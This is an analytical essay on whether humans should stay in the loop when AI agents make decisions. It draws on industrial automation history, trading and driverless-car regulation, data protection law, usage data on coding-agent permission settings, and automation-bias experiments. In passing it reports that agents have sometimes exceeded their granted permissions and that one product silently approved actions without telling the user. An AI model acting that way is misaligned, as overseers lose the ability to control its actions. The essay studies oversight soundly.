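The proposal's weak point is that autonomy is easy to add. In his 2024 essay, Aguirre gave a 90% chance that known techniques, such as wrapping a model in software that lets it act, would be enough to match people at pursuing goals. A company with a general and highly intelligent model could therefore create the forbidden combination with a software update. Regulators would have to rely mostly on the computing limits, which makes the proposal more of a capability halt than it first appears. Companies also already sell general models as agents, and if those count as highly intelligent, the ban would remove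 products that customers use every day.

### How much the failures prove

Supporters of a halt can reply that less than four years is a short trial. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill on nuclear tests in April 1954, after fallout from an American test sickened a Japanese fishing crew. The first test ban treaty came nine years later, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The INF Treaty followed a change of leader in Moscow, and Syria joined the chemical weapons ban only after a massacre. An observer in 1957 could have listed several failed attempts to stop nuclear tests and concluded, wrongly, that no test ban would ever hold.

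The events of 2026 partly support this reply. An incident that hurt nobody helped persuade the four biggest labs to accept a slower pace, and a worse one might move governments. So far, though, the result is only a voluntary accord and a 14-day wait. The reply could also excuse any number of failures, since supporters can always say that the disaster has not happened yet. There is also less time to act on AI than there was on nuclear testing. If progress continued at Epoch AI's rate for nine years, the index would rise by another 126 points, about four times its gain since September 2024. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that time matters even if AI systems do most of the safety work, because each generation has to be safe before it helps build the next.

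Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, ending the Republican majority that made the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call. Some AI safety campaigners also hesitate to support a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

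## Commercial histories: what happens when the human is a cost

Jensen Huang's claim that market forces already make companies careful is half right. A company that loses money when its machine makes a mistake has a reason to pay someone to check the machine's work, but only while the checking costs less than the mistakes would. Armed forces rarely consider wages when deciding whether to keep a launch officer, so commercial automation is a better guide than military history to how companies will treat AI agents.

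### A break-even rule

Human review pays for itself when

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from an error > cost of a review

Suppose a bank uses software to approve loans. The software is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs the bank $2,000. A review then saves the bank 0.5% × 60% × $2,000, or $6 on average. If a review costs $3, the bank keeps the reviewer. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.1%, each review saves only $1.20, and the bank drops the reviewer even though they still catch 60% of the errors. The break-even point is an error rate of 0.25%.

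The bank might still keep a few reviewers. If four-fifths of the remaining errors fall among the riskiest tenth of loans, the error rate there is 0.8% and each review there saves $9.60. A company may therefore narrow its cap on autonomy to the hard cases instead of removing it.

The bank counts only its own losses. If borrowers bear $1,500 of each $2,000 loss, a review saves the bank $1.50 even at the original error rate. The bank will drop the reviewer, although each review saves the bank and its customers $6 in total. Courts and regulators can change this by making the bank pay the whole loss.

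With nuclear weapons, the potential loss is far greater than any saving from removing the human. Suppose an accidental nuclear war would destroy $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and an automatic launch system had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting one each year. A crew that caught 60% of such errors would be worth $600 million a year, far more than its wages. The main disadvantage of a human crew is delay, which is why the planners of Perimeter were tempted to automate.

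### Lifts

According to Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, engineers at the lift maker Otis finished a control system in early 1925 that stored several calls and stopped at each floor in turn. Otis sold one version for operators and another for passengers to run themselves. One writer promised that an automatic lift "never loafs in the hallways", and an Otis speaker told building owners in 1927 that two lifts running day and night needed four operators, at about $4,000 a year.

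Quiet apartment buildings were the first that could do without operators. Some busier buildings bought lifts that could be switched between operator and passenger control, so an operator ran them during the rush hours and passengers pressed the buttons the rest of the day. This is the same approach as the bank's policy of reviewing only the riskiest loans.

Large office buildings took another 25 years to adopt operatorless lifts. An Otis engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in Dallas. He presumably meant the first modern system, since passengers had been running lifts in apartment buildings for decades. Price was no longer much of an obstacle. Otis's self-service lifts for busy offices cost only 2½% more to install than lifts with operators, according to Time's *Goods & Services*.

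The number of lift operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in November 1963, according to their union president in a news item reproduced in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*. The Empire State Building was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, a saving of about $6,150 per operator per year.

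The operators had a strong union. *Our History*, an account by the union's successor, SEIU 32BJ, describes a six-day strike in September 1945 that kept about 1.5 million New Yorkers from work and ended in a ten-year peace agreement. The strike won the operators better terms, but owners also learned how expensive it was to depend on them. In the break-even rule, the risk of another strike raises the cost of keeping a person.

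The law gave lift operators little protection. One local code in New York State required an experienced adult to run every passenger lift except fully automatic ones, so the requirement no longer applied once a lift was fully automated.

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) found that, of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only that of lift operator had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation, as Charter's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* recounts. That is reassuring about jobs but less so about autonomy caps, because a company can take a decision away from people without abolishing anyone's occupation.

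### Trains

Trains look easy to automate because they run on a closed track. In January 1962 New York began running an automatic train on a short subway shuttle, with a motorman on board to satisfy the union. A fire destroyed the train two years later. Lille, in northern France, opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Paris finished converting its oldest line in 2012, after finding other work for the drivers.

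Most metro lines still have drivers, more than forty years after Lille showed that a city could run trains without them. Unions and the cost of conversion are both part of the reason. An old line usually needs new signals and platform barriers before the operator can save any wages. Some driverless railways keep staff on board. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, has an attendant on each train who works the doors and can drive if the computer fails.

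### From three people in the cockpit to two

Airliners once carried a flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems while two pilots flew. By the 1960s manufacturers could automate enough of this work to design jets for a crew of two. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in February 1968, but union opposition forced it to fly the type with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, acknowledges in *Aviation's Safeguard* that its policy was partly why early 737s carried a third crew member.

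The dispute reached a crisis when the US aviation regulator approved a new jet, the DC-9-80, to fly with a cockpit crew of two in August 1980. The pilots threatened to strike, and the White House averted a walkout in March 1981 by agreeing to an independent review. The review, by the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981), also considered the coming Boeing 757 and 767. It concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported.

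The third cockpit seat disappeared gradually. The Australian airline Ansett ordered its 767s with three-person cockpits even though a two-pilot version was coming, according to Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three*. Airlines kept flight engineers on older jets designed for three until they retired the planes. But the union had lost the safety argument, and new airliners came with two cockpit seats.

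### The second pilot

Manufacturers have since proposed that one pilot fly alone for two to two and a half hours during the cruise while the other sleeps. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet, although one may already nap for up to 45 minutes.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea that included two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, identified several jobs that the second pilot does just by being awake:

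- *Noticing that a colleague is ill.* A fellow pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to detect incapacitation. Cameras and heart monitors are less reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
- *Catching mistakes.* In one simulated flight, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back and they worked through the decision together.
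- *Taking over at once.* A pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.

EASA concluded that manufacturers could not sufficiently demonstrate safety equal to that of two pilots in today's cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. Pilots' unions had also opposed single-pilot operations, according to Airport Technology's *EASA suspends single pilot operations*.

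This is a good precedent for a cap, because the manufacturers had to prove that removing a person was safe, and when they couldn't, the person stayed. It is a weaker test of whether a cap survives commercial pressure. Both pilots would still have been on the aircraft, and Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for new automation and training without a clear saving unless regulators also let crews work longer hours. EASA has also left the question open, saying that a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors its pilots might one day justify a different rule.

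### Share trading

Human approval disappeared from most share trading because people are far too slow. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell more than 5% in minutes and then recovered. That November the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule for brokers whose computers, or whose customers' computers, send orders straight to an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and so would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

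The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed a pre-set financial limit or look like mistakes. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year, but the rule doesn't require anyone to approve each trade.

The broker Knight Capital lacked good safeguards when its trading system failed in 2012. In July, it installed new software incorrectly, which reactivated a defective function that the company had left in the system for years. When the market opened on 1 August, the system did not register that it had already filled its customers' orders, so it kept sending more. It sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 (SEC, 2013), and Knight lost over $460 million.

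People could have stopped the losses, but not by approving each order. At five seconds per order, checking 4 million orders in 45 minutes would have taken about 7,400 reviewers. Staff had a more realistic chance to intervene before the market opened, when the system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on the emails.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the 2010 rule. The SEC faulted Knight's automatic limits, testing and emergency instructions, but did not suggest that people go back to handling each trade. European regulators require someone to monitor automated trading as it happens, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately.

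These rules have lasted because they cost little per trade and bind every competitor. They are a useful model for AI agents, since a company could block any payment above a set amount without paying someone to review the small ones. But they limit autonomy much less than requiring human approval would, because people set the limit in advance and the machine makes every decision below it.

### Cars without drivers

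Replacing a hypothetical taxi driver who earns $20 an hour and completes two trips an hour would save $10 a trip. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, gives more than half a million rides a week, so at that rate it would save more than $5 million a week.

California uses permits to decide where such cars may operate. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

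On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said that incident involved no collisions or injuries. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) describes another Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

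The order restricts both of Waymo's permits for driverless cars, one for carrying passengers and one for testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. It had offered freeway trips in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

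The ban is striking because Waymo's overall safety record is good. In its own published analyses, the company found that its cars have substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. But Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public only since November 2025, so most of the driving behind that record was probably on city streets. A car can also have few crashes and still fail in a way no sober driver would, and three cars making the same mistake in one place suggests the whole fleet shares the fault. California left the service running in cities, where the evidence is strongest.

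### Laws that keep a person in civil decisions

Some laws require a human regardless of the break-even rule. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and developed from a similar 1995 rule. It gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, such as loan refusals, that have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to step in.

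The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a lender could comply by having an employee click through whatever the software recommends. Experiments can test whether such an employee really decides. The EU's highest court narrowed the loophole in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself count as the decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

Lawmakers are now considering looser wording. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present rule as a general ban that the European Commission wants to move away from. Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states were still negotiating the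 proposal in mid-2026. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) criticised them in June for trimming it; Barczentewicz wanted a bolder reform of the GDPR. Britain, which kept the EU rule when it left, has already relaxed it. A 2025 act allows most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

The break-even rule helps explain the appeal of review on request. If 2% of customers ask for a human and each review costs $3, the average cost is 6 cents a decision. But customers who don't know a machine made a mistake won't ask.

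The EU's AI Act instead requires developers, under Article 14, to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, so that a person can understand, override and stop them. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act first. The Council, which represents member states, approved the changes on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 27 July as the date they took effect, six days before the original deadline. *Digital Omnibus package*, a summary the law firm Osborne Clarke wrote before the final vote, put the latest start at August 2028, or August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. The oversight requirement survived, but companies have not yet had to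 bear its full cost.

California passed a narrower law in 2024. Since January 2025, health insurers there may not let software deny, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional has to make that decision, though software may still approve care alone. The law requires a human where the insurer has least reason to pay for one, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial mostly hurts the patient and may save the insurer money.

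### What kept people and what removed them

Unions delayed job losses. The pilots kept a third person in United's 737s for 13 years, long enough for many flight engineers to finish their careers. But a union's power depends on the employer needing its members, so each automatic lift made a strike by lift operators less of a threat.

Accidents mostly led to tighter controls on machines or to a pause. After Knight's loss, regulators enforced better automatic limits, and after the construction closure, Waymo stopped using freeways. Neither response put people back into the decisions that machines had taken over.

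Liability gives Waymo a strong reason to avoid crashes, because it has no driver to blame. A company with a human supervisor may be able to shift the blame to that person, so it could keep a supervisor who catches few errors. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

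Regulators were most effective when the company had to prove its case before it removed anyone, as in the European cockpit study. California, by contrast, acted after Waymo's cars were already on the freeways and had made mistakes there.

Most of the removals were meant to save money, but old equipment slowed them. Building owners dismissed lift operators when they replaced the lifts, and airlines dropped the third cockpit crew member when they bought new jets. Companies that use AI agents won't have that delay, because they can often remove an approval step by changing a setting.

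Supporters of caps can still draw on this record, because in all these industries governments limited what machines could do unaided, and hardly anyone tried to stop engineers from improving them. But those improvements made it harder to justify keeping the human.

### Whether any cap outlasted proof that the machine was safer

No case here clearly shows a company choosing to keep a person after good evidence that the machine was safer alone. The closest examples have other explanations. United kept its third crew member for years after Boeing had designed a jet for two, but it did so under union pressure, and the arrangement ended in the year the task force reported. Metro drivers remain despite decades of safe driverless service elsewhere, largely because conversion is expensive. The second airline pilot is not a test case, because nobody has shown that one pilot is enough. Waymo's freeway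 ban is the closest example of a limit on a machine with a better record than people, but it was less than a month old in early December, and Waymo is working with the state to end it.

Article 22 of the GDPR is different because it doesn't depend on the machine being worse than a person. Someone refused a loan can demand human review even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the bank's staff, much as a defendant can demand a hearing even if the police are usually right. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance, unlike his objection to autonomous weapons, also didn't depend on the machine being worse. A cap based on a right still applies however accurate the machine becomes, though Britain's 2025 act shows that lawmakers can loosen it once enough companies find it expensive.

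## Usage data: how much AI agents are allowed to do alone

AI companies record how customers use approval settings, so their data show, almost in real time, people handing decisions to machines. Most of the figures come from firms that sell agents, and most are about programming, where agents spread first.

### What became of one approval step

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before each action, which capped its autonomy, though any user could lift the cap.

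Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

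That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who started, and they may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. Interrupting is also an imprecise measure of oversight. In 17% of interruptions the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had already got enough help.

By summer 2026 the approval step stopped very little. Users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were willing to say no when the question seemed worth their attention. But 62% of users had at some point either told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

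On 14 August Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans so that software reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the session returns to manual approval. Large corporate customers initially had to opt in to the new mode, and their administrators can turn it off.

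Anthropic had a commercial interest in the change. It reports that business customers who adopted the new mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The most enthusiastic customers may have adopted it first, which would inflate that number. Anthropic also had a reasonable safety argument, which is that a looser cap can protect people more than a strict one that they turn off. The payroll company Gusto, for example, switched because engineers tired of the prompts were starting to bypass the checks entirely.

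*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers with no product to sell, offers similar evidence. It covered 203 developers who use coding agents from various companies. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. The sample is small and self-selected. The careful reviewers mostly checked the finished code, which may show no trace of a command that deleted data or read a password.

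### What other products allow

Some agents never offered users an approval step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 products using the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues proposed. Chat assistants were at the lower levels, and agents that operate a web browser were at the top two. Five of the products were hard for users to steer once the agent had started. Another six were business platforms where an event such as a new email can start an agent with nobody involved. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent.

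A permission setting can also cover less than its name suggests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. It found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. In Claude, with the setting on "Needs approval", software sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. The paper's example was creating an email draft, which is harmless until someone sends it. Still, a company that relied on that setting would have been wrong about which actions needed a user's approval.

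*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that an agent has more autonomy than the policy states if people approve its actions as a formality. It suggests judging an approval step by how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. A 3% rejection rate looks poor on the second measure, but it would also be low if nearly all the commands were safe.

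### How much work agents finish alone

The companies that build the most advanced models also measure how much of their own work agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers research tasks that staff handed to agents and that would have taken a person two to four hours. The company estimates that agents finished 46% of them unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs, but 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to customers.

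The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, although running its own models costs OpenAI less than it charges customers. Few companies would spend that much per researcher just to save on wages, so OpenAI is evidently paying for speed.

It also sells agents, so it benefits when customers believe an agent can work unsupervised. Publishing the 25% figure is some evidence that it didn't choose only flattering numbers. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. The improvement since March is larger than it looks if researchers now give agents harder work, and smaller if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

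Google had nearly the opposite incentive, because a high level of human involvement is reassuring in a document that argues a model is safe to release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, assesses the risk of AI taking over AI research, among other risks. It finds no significant overall acceleration of that research, and that people remain involved even where parts of the work are being automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code.

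The two companies' numbers can't be compared directly because one counts tasks of a certain length that an agent completed, while Google's counts code changes of any size in which a person played some part. If a programmer corrected an agent once during a long job, the whole change would presumably be included in Google's 88%.

Anthropic's figures show a large gap between how much code Claude writes and how much of the work it directs. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). That month the company also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Such fast progress appeals to investors, and Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later. It also supports the company's argument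 for slowing down. OpenAI made both points over one weekend in September, when it described how AI was speeding up its research and its chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

The broadest count from outside the AI companies comes from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, though its owner, Microsoft, sells a coding agent. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted 17% of new pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. Agents drafted 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. Those figures imply that total pull requests, including those that people drafted, rose from roughly 108 million to as many as 275 million.

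*GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes how an agent's draft normally still goes into a queue for review. But a team whose queue has grown two and a half times in six months has to hire reviewers, spend less time on each change or let software do some of the reviewing. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Pistillo and colleagues would expect from Amdahl's law.

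### Whether people stay because of a rule

If a person is involved only because the agent would fail without them, the agent's autonomy is not capped, and the person will stop being involved when the agent improves.

OpenAI's figures mostly measure what agents were unable to do. Its researchers gave the agents whole tasks and wanted them finished, but the agents could not finish 54% of them. The share that agents finished alone then doubled in seven months, which is consistent with a limit on ability. Google's 88% could include both people who steered a code change to correct the agent and people who did so because a company rule requires someone to answer for the change.

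Anthropic's records of why Claude Code stops are more useful here. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, and 13% to clarify a vague request. Another 12% were to ask for a password or other access that the agent lacked, and 11% were to get approval. Only about 23% of the stops involved permission. In the rest, the agent mostly needed information or a preference that only the user could supply. Claude sorted the stops into these categories, so the shares are approximate.

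Some evidence suggests that people hold back agents that could do more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth and did not jump when better models came out, so Anthropic infers that users were coming to trust abilities the agent already had. It calls the unused ability a "deployment overhang". The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January and the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

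Anthropic also contrasts the longest turns, which it puts at about 42 minutes in this comparison, with an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The two numbers measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledges, because an agent might do five hours of human work in 40 minutes.

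If the overhang is real, it slightly supports the case for caps, because it means people do not immediately delegate everything they could. But this restraint came from unfamiliarity, and it faded with use even when the agent had not improved.

If employers reserved certain kinds of work for people, autonomy should also differ a lot between activities. Wu and colleagues found that it differed more between developers than between activities, which suggests that personal habit plays a role, although some of the developers may work for stricter companies. A deliberate cap would presumably involve people most in the work that is hardest to undo or understand. Yet in Anthropic's data from outside customers, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex, partly because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical.

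### What companies say they will not delegate

Companies do state some limits. Anthropic still recommends, but does not require, that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. A firmer limit is that the software that reviews Claude Code's actions should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Businesses can add their own prohibitions.

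This second limit is a real autonomy cap because it reserves a decision for people no matter how capable the agent is. It also requires little sacrifice, since few programmers need to send company secrets anywhere, and in that respect it resembles the governments' nuclear pledges. Anthropic sacrificed far more by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons.

Developers seem to want more limits of this kind. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, they asked in more than half of their answers for agents with firm boundaries, visible actions or reversible effects. Boundaries can therefore lead people to delegate more overall, as automatic limits on orders did in share trading. Agents have sometimes exceeded the permissions people gave them, so these boundaries work better when something other than the agent enforces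 them.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors, goes much further. It argues that risk grows as people cede control, and that nobody should build a system that can write and run its own code beyond any constraints its developers set in advance. The proposal looks late given the usage data, because an agent that writes code and runs it without permission checks is already close to such a system, and users can get one by changing a setting. Many people who do so confine the agent to an isolated computer where it can do little harm, a precaution that counts in their favour by the paper's reasoning.

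### Governing a society and completing a task

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about how much should be delegated to AI. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. They reason that if driverless cars crash less than people do, people should drive less, and that once an AI can prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it do so becomes hard to defend. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

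Amodei replied that the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end. He opposes AI government, however efficient it might be, because people would lose the right to rule themselves. But he said that letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software is often desirable and would save many lives. Even there he would slow or stop some uses, such as those that threaten severe job losses, and he wants people to supervise AI that builds the next generation of AI.

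Distinguishing limits on governing from limits on tasks is useful because limits on governing rest on rights, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, while limits on tasks depend mostly on performance and should loosen as the evidence improves. In February Amodei said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over", which fits this view of task limits. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

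It is less clear how to treat tasks that together amount to governing. An AI that assesses every application for housing benefit is running part of the state, even though each assessment is a single task. In a 2024 essay, Amodei himself described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. The Straits Times noted that his reply in November did not address his earlier remarks.

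He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The usage data partly support him, since OpenAI also sells agents that act alone. The data support the same charge against Anthropic, which says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight but stopped asking most users for approval by default. None of these executives has promised to keep a person involved in any ordinary business decision.

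### Firms and armed forces compared

How well the military precedents for autonomy caps carry over to companies depends on four differences.

| | Nuclear launch | Missile defence | AI agents in a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss from a mistake | Everyone, including the leader | Friendly crews and civilians | The company, its customers and outsiders |
| Who gains from speed | A state that fears losing its weapons first | A crew under attack | The company, on every working day |
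| Who can be punished | Possibly nobody is left to do it | The officer in charge | An employee, or the company through fines and lawsuits |
| How often the decision arises | Almost never | A few times in a war | Dozens or hundreds of times a day per user |

A leader who delegates a nuclear launch to a machine shares in the catastrophe if the machine is wrong, but a company bears only part of the losses from its agent's mistakes. Under the break-even rule, it will therefore spend too little on review. This problem is smaller in programming, because an agent that wipes a database usually harms the firm that deployed it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, but almost half of the actions in that sample were in software engineering. As agents move into finance and medical records, more of the losses will fall on people who had no say in how much the agents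 were allowed to do.

Armed forces want machines to decide quickly when an enemy is attacking, which is not the case for most of the year. A company gains from speed all the time, and so do its competitors. Suppose a developer gets 100 permission requests a day. Answering them at ten seconds each takes about 17 minutes, but if the developer is busy with something else and takes three minutes to notice each request, the agent sits idle for five hours. This waiting is the main drawback of the cap, and it grows as agents become able to work for longer, particularly overnight.

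Military officers who can be punished for how their weapons are used have a reason to keep the decision to use them. A survey of 448 Microsoft developers, cited by Wu and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Developers would accept less autonomy from AI in work whose outcome they were responsible for. This restraint may weaken when the vendor chooses the default, because a manager can more easily question a developer for switching off a safety check than for keeping the vendor's setting. Officers also spend years learning which decisions are theirs, while few companies have had AI agents long enough to teach employees the same.

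Nuclear launch decisions are far rarer than the decisions people make when supervising AI agents. A rule that a person must order a launch doesn't interfere with daily work, and people don't get bored of applying it. But a programmer who has approved the same harmless command from an agent 40 times is likely to approve the next one without reading it. After a million actions, a company can also work out how often the agent was wrong and how often the reviewer noticed, and it may find that the reviewer added little. Nobody can collect such a record for nuclear war, so there is no comparable data to support the argument that a machine would do better.

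How often a decision comes up probably matters more than whether the organisation is military. Armies under pressure treat common decisions much as companies do, as with Patriot in 1991 and drones in Ukraine. Companies also face a few decisions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse, such as whether to release a new model or give an agent control of an industrial plant. Waiting a day for a person to make these decisions does little harm, and there is no long record showing that the person is unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues found that people at AI companies still make the go or no-go decisions of this kind. The military precedents support a cap on those decisions far better than they support one on the many small approvals a programmer gives each day.

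## Experiments and surveys: whether a human who is kept still decides

A rule that a person must approve each decision limits a machine only if the person catches its mistakes. The Patriot crews of 2003 and the programmers who approve almost every request from an agent give reason to doubt that people do, but records of such cases seldom show whether the people were careless or the machine was usually right. Researchers can tell these apart in experiments because they decide when the machine is wrong.

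Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. People with this bias may act on bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, classify military aircraft as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds a "team member" then gave an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether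 it was right.

With AI advice, people who knew the least about AI had about a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, while people who know more understand its limits. Few people were at the top of that scale, though, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching could also correct a mistake, so these figures are a better measure of how much people relied on the AI than of how often it misled them.

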